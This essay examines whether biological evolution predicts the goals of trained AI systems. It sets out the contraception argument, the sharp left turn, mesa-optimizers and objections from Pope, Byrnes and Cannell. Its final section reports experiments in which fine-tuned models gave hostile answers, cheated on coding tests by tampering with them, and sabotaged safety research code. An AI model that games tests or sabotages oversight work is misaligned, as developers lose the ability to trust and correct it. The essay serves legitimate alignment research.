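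Designers in the model also have no foresight. Each new cost is independent of the old one, so a part inherits nothing from its previous version, and the network of connections never changes. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better by using science and knowledge of earlier designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. A scientific discovery can make new kinds of part possible, including some that random draws from a fixed range would never produce.

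## Which differences from biological evolution limit what can be inferred?

An animal inherits a genome, which builds a brain that still has to learn most things. Neural network training usually has no such intermediate step, because gradient descent directly sets the weights that determine the network's behavior. Differences like this hardly affect inferences about how often random changes do harm, but they matter much more when people use human evolution to predict what goals trained AI systems will have.

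### What gets inherited

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or about 750 megabytes at two bits per base. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) compares the genome with the more than 100 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in the outer part of the human brain. There are over 30,000 synapses per base, so the genome can't list their settings one by one. Byrnes concludes that people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives. He later added that counting synapses can overstate how much a brain stores, since a perfectly regular grid of them would store nothing, but he thinks the conclusion holds even under very cautious assumptions.

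Gradient descent has no comparable bottleneck. The 405-billion-weight version of the language model Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, roughly a thousand times the size of the genome. Training also supplies information faster than selection does. Selection supplies one bit when it picks one of two equally likely variants, and about ten bits when it picks one of a thousand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate that natural selection supplied a handful of bits per generation in our ancestors (*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, 2025, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). One gradient calculation gives a slope for every weight, although many of those slopes will be noisy or redundant.

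Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training is unlikely to produce human-like honesty or friendship, because gradient descent is under less pressure than natural selection to find simple solutions. In their account, a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Genes that made people care about honesty were a simpler way to make them look trustworthy, so selection sometimes favoured real honesty. Gradient descent has room to encode a huge number of separate patterns of conversation.

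The same difference can support a more hopeful conclusion. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that the genome can't directly refer to ideas that a brain learns, such as death or family, so it must use cruder signals such as pain and taste. By contrast, developers can directly score a model's answers about honesty. But neither argument establishes how a network behaves in situations that training didn't cover, and neither does having more weights to adjust.

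Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture passes on only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it still accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The one part in 10,000 is an assumption, but the gap is wide enough to help explain why human abilities grew so quickly once people could teach one another.

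A copied network keeps everything the original learned, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump during AI training. He thinks progress could still accelerate if AI systems contribute to AI research, but by a different mechanism. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, replies that passing on ideas is only part of how humans advanced, because people also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones. He expects large changes from AI systems that can do this in any field without human help.

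### Shifting fitness and written scores

In biology, an organism's success depends on what other organisms are doing. Longer legs help a wolf less once every other wolf has them, and the prey may be getting faster too. Selection can even make a whole population worse off. A commenter called TekhneMakre gives an example in the discussion of Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 1% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene lowers everyone's reproduction as it spreads, by 10% once everyone has it. Because carriers always have the advantage, the gene takes over, and the population then leaves about 9% fewer offspring than before the gene appeared.

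A small enough gradient step can't raise a fixed loss in this way. Biologists also disagree about whether natural selection maximizes any overall quantity. The usual candidate is inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's own reproduction plus its effect on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. Paternotte (2020) reports that biologists have not established that organisms evolve to act as if to maximize it. Fisher's results also don't show that average fitness should keep rising.

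Kaj Sotala (2023) points out in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that evolution favoured different traits at different times, whereas someone training a network to classify pictures keeps rewarding the same thing. Sotala therefore expects trained systems to be much more likely to do what their developers selected them for.

The assumption that training has a fixed target works best for tasks such as classifying pictures. When a program learns a game by playing copies of itself, its opponents improve along with it. Many language models learn from a second network that imitates human judgments, and developers may update that network or change the mix of tasks partway through. Even a fixed score can leave out something the developers care about. If a coding task counts only the tests that pass, a program that tampers with the tests scores as well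 as one that solves the problem.

### Is training like evolution or like a lifetime?

Researchers disagree about whether training resembles evolution or learning within a lifetime. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution. He compares human learning to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from material in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Byrnes compares gradient descent to what a person learns after birth, and the genome to the program that engineers write to run the training.

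| In biology | Buckman's counterpart | Byrnes's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gradient descent | Engineers, sometimes helped by an automated search over a few settings |
| Genome | Trained weights | The training program |
| Learning during life | In-context learning | Gradient descent |
| A knowledgeable adult | The model after reading its prompt | The trained model |

Buckman points out that his version of the analogy explains several ways training looks unlike human learning. Training needs far more text than any person reads and can wipe out an old skill while adding a new one, and evolution is also slow and can lose old abilities. When a model picks up a skill from a few examples in its prompt, that looks more like human learning. He also cites the mathematical link between selection and gradients. But he concedes that large models have more parameters than human DNA has room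 for, and that a model starting a conversation knows far more than a newborn.

Byrnes expects engineers to design the learning method for AI that can learn as broadly as humans do, as they have designed nearly all successful learning methods so far. An automated search would have to let each candidate method learn about the world from scratch before scoring it, which he thinks would take weeks or months. At one month per candidate, ten years of testing them one after another would cover only 120. Each test would yield about one bit of information, so the search could tune some settings but not invent a new way of learning.

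Byrnes allows an exception if training produces both a large stock of knowledge and a way of extending it indefinitely without further changes to the weights. He wrote in 2021 that GPT-3, an early large language model, partly fit this description, but he doubted that its approach would produce a system that fully fit it. He expected this part of his argument to draw the most objections.

Later models can learn a lot from a prompt. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book and other reference material in its prompt. It did about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. This supports Buckman, because the model's weights didn't change. But the model could use the grammar book only because it had already learned English and a good deal about other languages in training.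 A newborn doesn't get that knowledge from its genome, which favours Byrnes.

A direct test would give two copies of a model the same material on a field absent from their training. One copy would have the material and its own notes in its prompt, and the other would learn the material by gradient descent. Buckman's comparison would look better if the copy with fixed weights kept improving for months and could solve problems that built on earlier discoveries, while Byrnes's would look better if lasting progress required changing the weights. The answer may differ between systems, and some have both levels, such as the populations of networks described earlier that combine gradient descent with selection.

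Which comparison people choose also affects what they expect about goals. In Buckman's version, training might give a model something like inborn drives. In Byrnes's version, developers choose the drives when they write the reward function, and training forms goals from those drives, as childhood does.

### The argument from human evolution to AI goals

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why brains that evolved through reproduction don't check whether sex will produce children before finding it pleasant. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), puts the problem more generally. Training (the "base optimizer") may produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal (a "mesa-optimizer"), and that goal may differ from the training objective. In the paper's biological example, evolution is the base optimizer and humans are mesa-optimizers.

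The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Selection favoured genes that spread.
2. It did so by giving our ancestors desires for things such as food, sex and friendship, which usually led to surviving children in the conditions of the time.
3. People now understand the connection between sex and reproduction, yet they use contraception and keep the desires.
4. So strong selection for one result can produce a mind that wants something else.
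5. Gradient descent also acts on results, so a trained AI system may want things that merely went along with a high score in training.

A difference between the learned goal and the intended one might not show until the system had options that it lacked in training, just as contraception let people have sex without reproducing. Yudkowsky and Soares expect abilities to carry over to new situations better than intended goals do. Training or experience can correct a false belief because it leads to failed predictions. An unintended goal that fits the training score as well as the intended one produces no such failures, so nothing corrects it. Soares calls the resulting danger a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't.

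Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, makes the modest claim that people don't literally aim at inclusive fitness and often give it up for other things. He separates this from a stronger claim, that if an AI system cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Contraception is good evidence for the modest claim, but the stronger one also depends on how much power the system has, how far its goals are from ours and whether anyone can correct it.

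*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals for people to depart from. But it also notes that the argument doesn't require evolution to have goals, since one can treat fitness as the counterpart of a loss function and observe that people don't try to maximize fitness.

Sotala's point about shifting selection has a similar answer. A commenter on Sotala's article accepts that people still have roughly the drives that selection gave them. The argument doesn't depend on a new drive appearing, because the same drive can have different results in different surroundings. A taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to soft drinks.

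### Are humans a success by evolution's measure?

Cannell accepts that people don't consciously aim at fitness but denies that this makes them a failure. He scores humans above 10,000 for the number of copies of their genes, on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. Evolution used many overlapping drives instead of a single conscious aim, and the combination worked. He adds that if intelligence usually stopped species from reproducing, we might find the ruins of earlier civilizations, but we don't.

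*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) is a debate between TekhneMakre and Cannell. TekhneMakre argues that humans are misaligned, comparing what people do to reproduce with what they could do. Few men try to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise more children choose not to. TekhneMakre attributes human population growth to technology that people wanted for other reasons and that also kept more of them alive. Cannell answers that many individuals in any species fail to reproduce, so alignment should be judged at the level of the species. In a large population, individual departures from fitness can average out.

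TekhneMakre eventually gave up the phrase "misaligned with evolution" because he decided that evolution has no preferences that people could fail to share. He kept the narrower claim that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a mind that tries to get something else.

Cannell and his critics are therefore measuring different things. He uses population size, which shows the outcome so far, while they point to what people do when contraception lets them satisfy their desires without reproducing. An AI system might do well on Cannell's measure as long as pursuing its own goals happened to help its developers. The missing ruins are also weak evidence, because if very few species ever became that intelligent, there would be few ruins to find either way.

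Cannell's reassurance also depends on there being many AI systems, so that no single one decides the outcome. He compares a single decisive AI to a medieval person taking over the world by magic. In that medieval case, he puts the chance that humanity would still do reasonably well in evolutionary terms at 50% to 90%, and he accepts that the corresponding risk from AI would be high.

### Objections about the level of comparison

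Pope argues that contraception is the wrong kind of evidence for the worry that a single trained AI system will behave differently after release. Each person's brain starts learning afresh. Someone born today, for example, comes to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. Ancient and modern humans therefore resemble two training runs on different data, rather than one trained system moved to new surroundings.

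Pope also argues that to repeat evolution's result, developers would have to build a learner whose inner objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the process that designed it, and let it run without supervision. He considers this an absurd way to build AI. The last condition is the easiest to imagine, since a company may want an AI agent to work alone for long periods. Even so, his objection makes step 3 much weaker as direct evidence about trained networks.

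Turner objected in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it but doesn't make the learner want reward itself. A person can know that cocaine would be intensely rewarding and still not want to try it. This counts against the idea that a trained system must end up trying to maximize its score. But it also implies that developers can't infer a system's goals from the score, so it is compatible with the modest form of the argument. Turner is more hopeful because the experiences that developers reinforce may shape a model's values in ways they can learn to predict.

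Byrnes agrees with Pope that a lifetime is the better comparison, but he doesn't think this removes the danger. He imagines a designer called Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. She chose their drives, such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food, tested the result in Africa and then left. When she returns, she finds video games, hormonal birth control and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave people. The drives she chose still work, but people have used their intelligence to create options she never considered. Byrnes thinks AI developers could be surprised in the same way by systems that keep learning and inventing.

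The story shows how a well-tested design could go wrong, but it isn't evidence of how often that would happen. Ev also never checks on humans during those 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch a system as it works and retrain it. Byrnes calls this supervision an important difference. He is less confident in testing before release, because a system that keeps learning will encounter ideas and choices that the tests didn't include.

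Byrnes also describes an opposing argument by Pope and Beren Millidge, who expect good intentions to carry over further than abilities. People can firmly oppose things they don't know how to do, such as making a deadly virus, so a model could learn that preference long before it gained the skill. Byrnes replies that this assumes the model has adopted the preference in a form that will survive large changes in its knowledge and options.

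*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares the developer to a dog breeder. Unlike natural selection, a breeder has a purpose and can stop breeding from animals that bite. Breeders can still get traits they did not choose, just as selection for long legs in wolves can also make them heavier. They can act only on the behaviour that the animals show.

### Unintended behaviour in trained models

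Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise using narrow biological analogies with care and warn against generic ones. Byrnes accepts evolution as proof that a learning process can produce a mind that doesn't aim at what the process optimizes for, but thinks evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed predictions. Researchers can run experiments on the models to make those predictions.

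In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the resulting model's answers were harmful or hostile to people, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

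Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in ways the training had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still behaved badly in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

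When MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

These results support the general warning that training can produce behaviour that no one scored or intended. But nothing about human evolution suggests that a stated reason for insecure code, or permission to cheat, would change the outcome so much. Upbringing is a slightly better comparison, since a child who cheats in a game where cheating is allowed needn't learn to be dishonest elsewhere. Unlike any animal, the models also started with what they had learned from vast amounts of human writing, in which unexplained security flaws may be connected with malicious people.

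Neither experiment measures how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers chose the flawed code and supplied the cheating methods. The argument from evolution is about lasting goals, and bad behaviour in a set of tests does not prove that a model has one.

Researchers can also look inside such models and try to repair them. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity linked to the kind of misbehaviour that Betley's team had reported, and largely reversed the misbehaviour with a few hundred examples of good behaviour. Developers can use methods like these before releasing a model, although a repaired model may still behave badly in untested situations.
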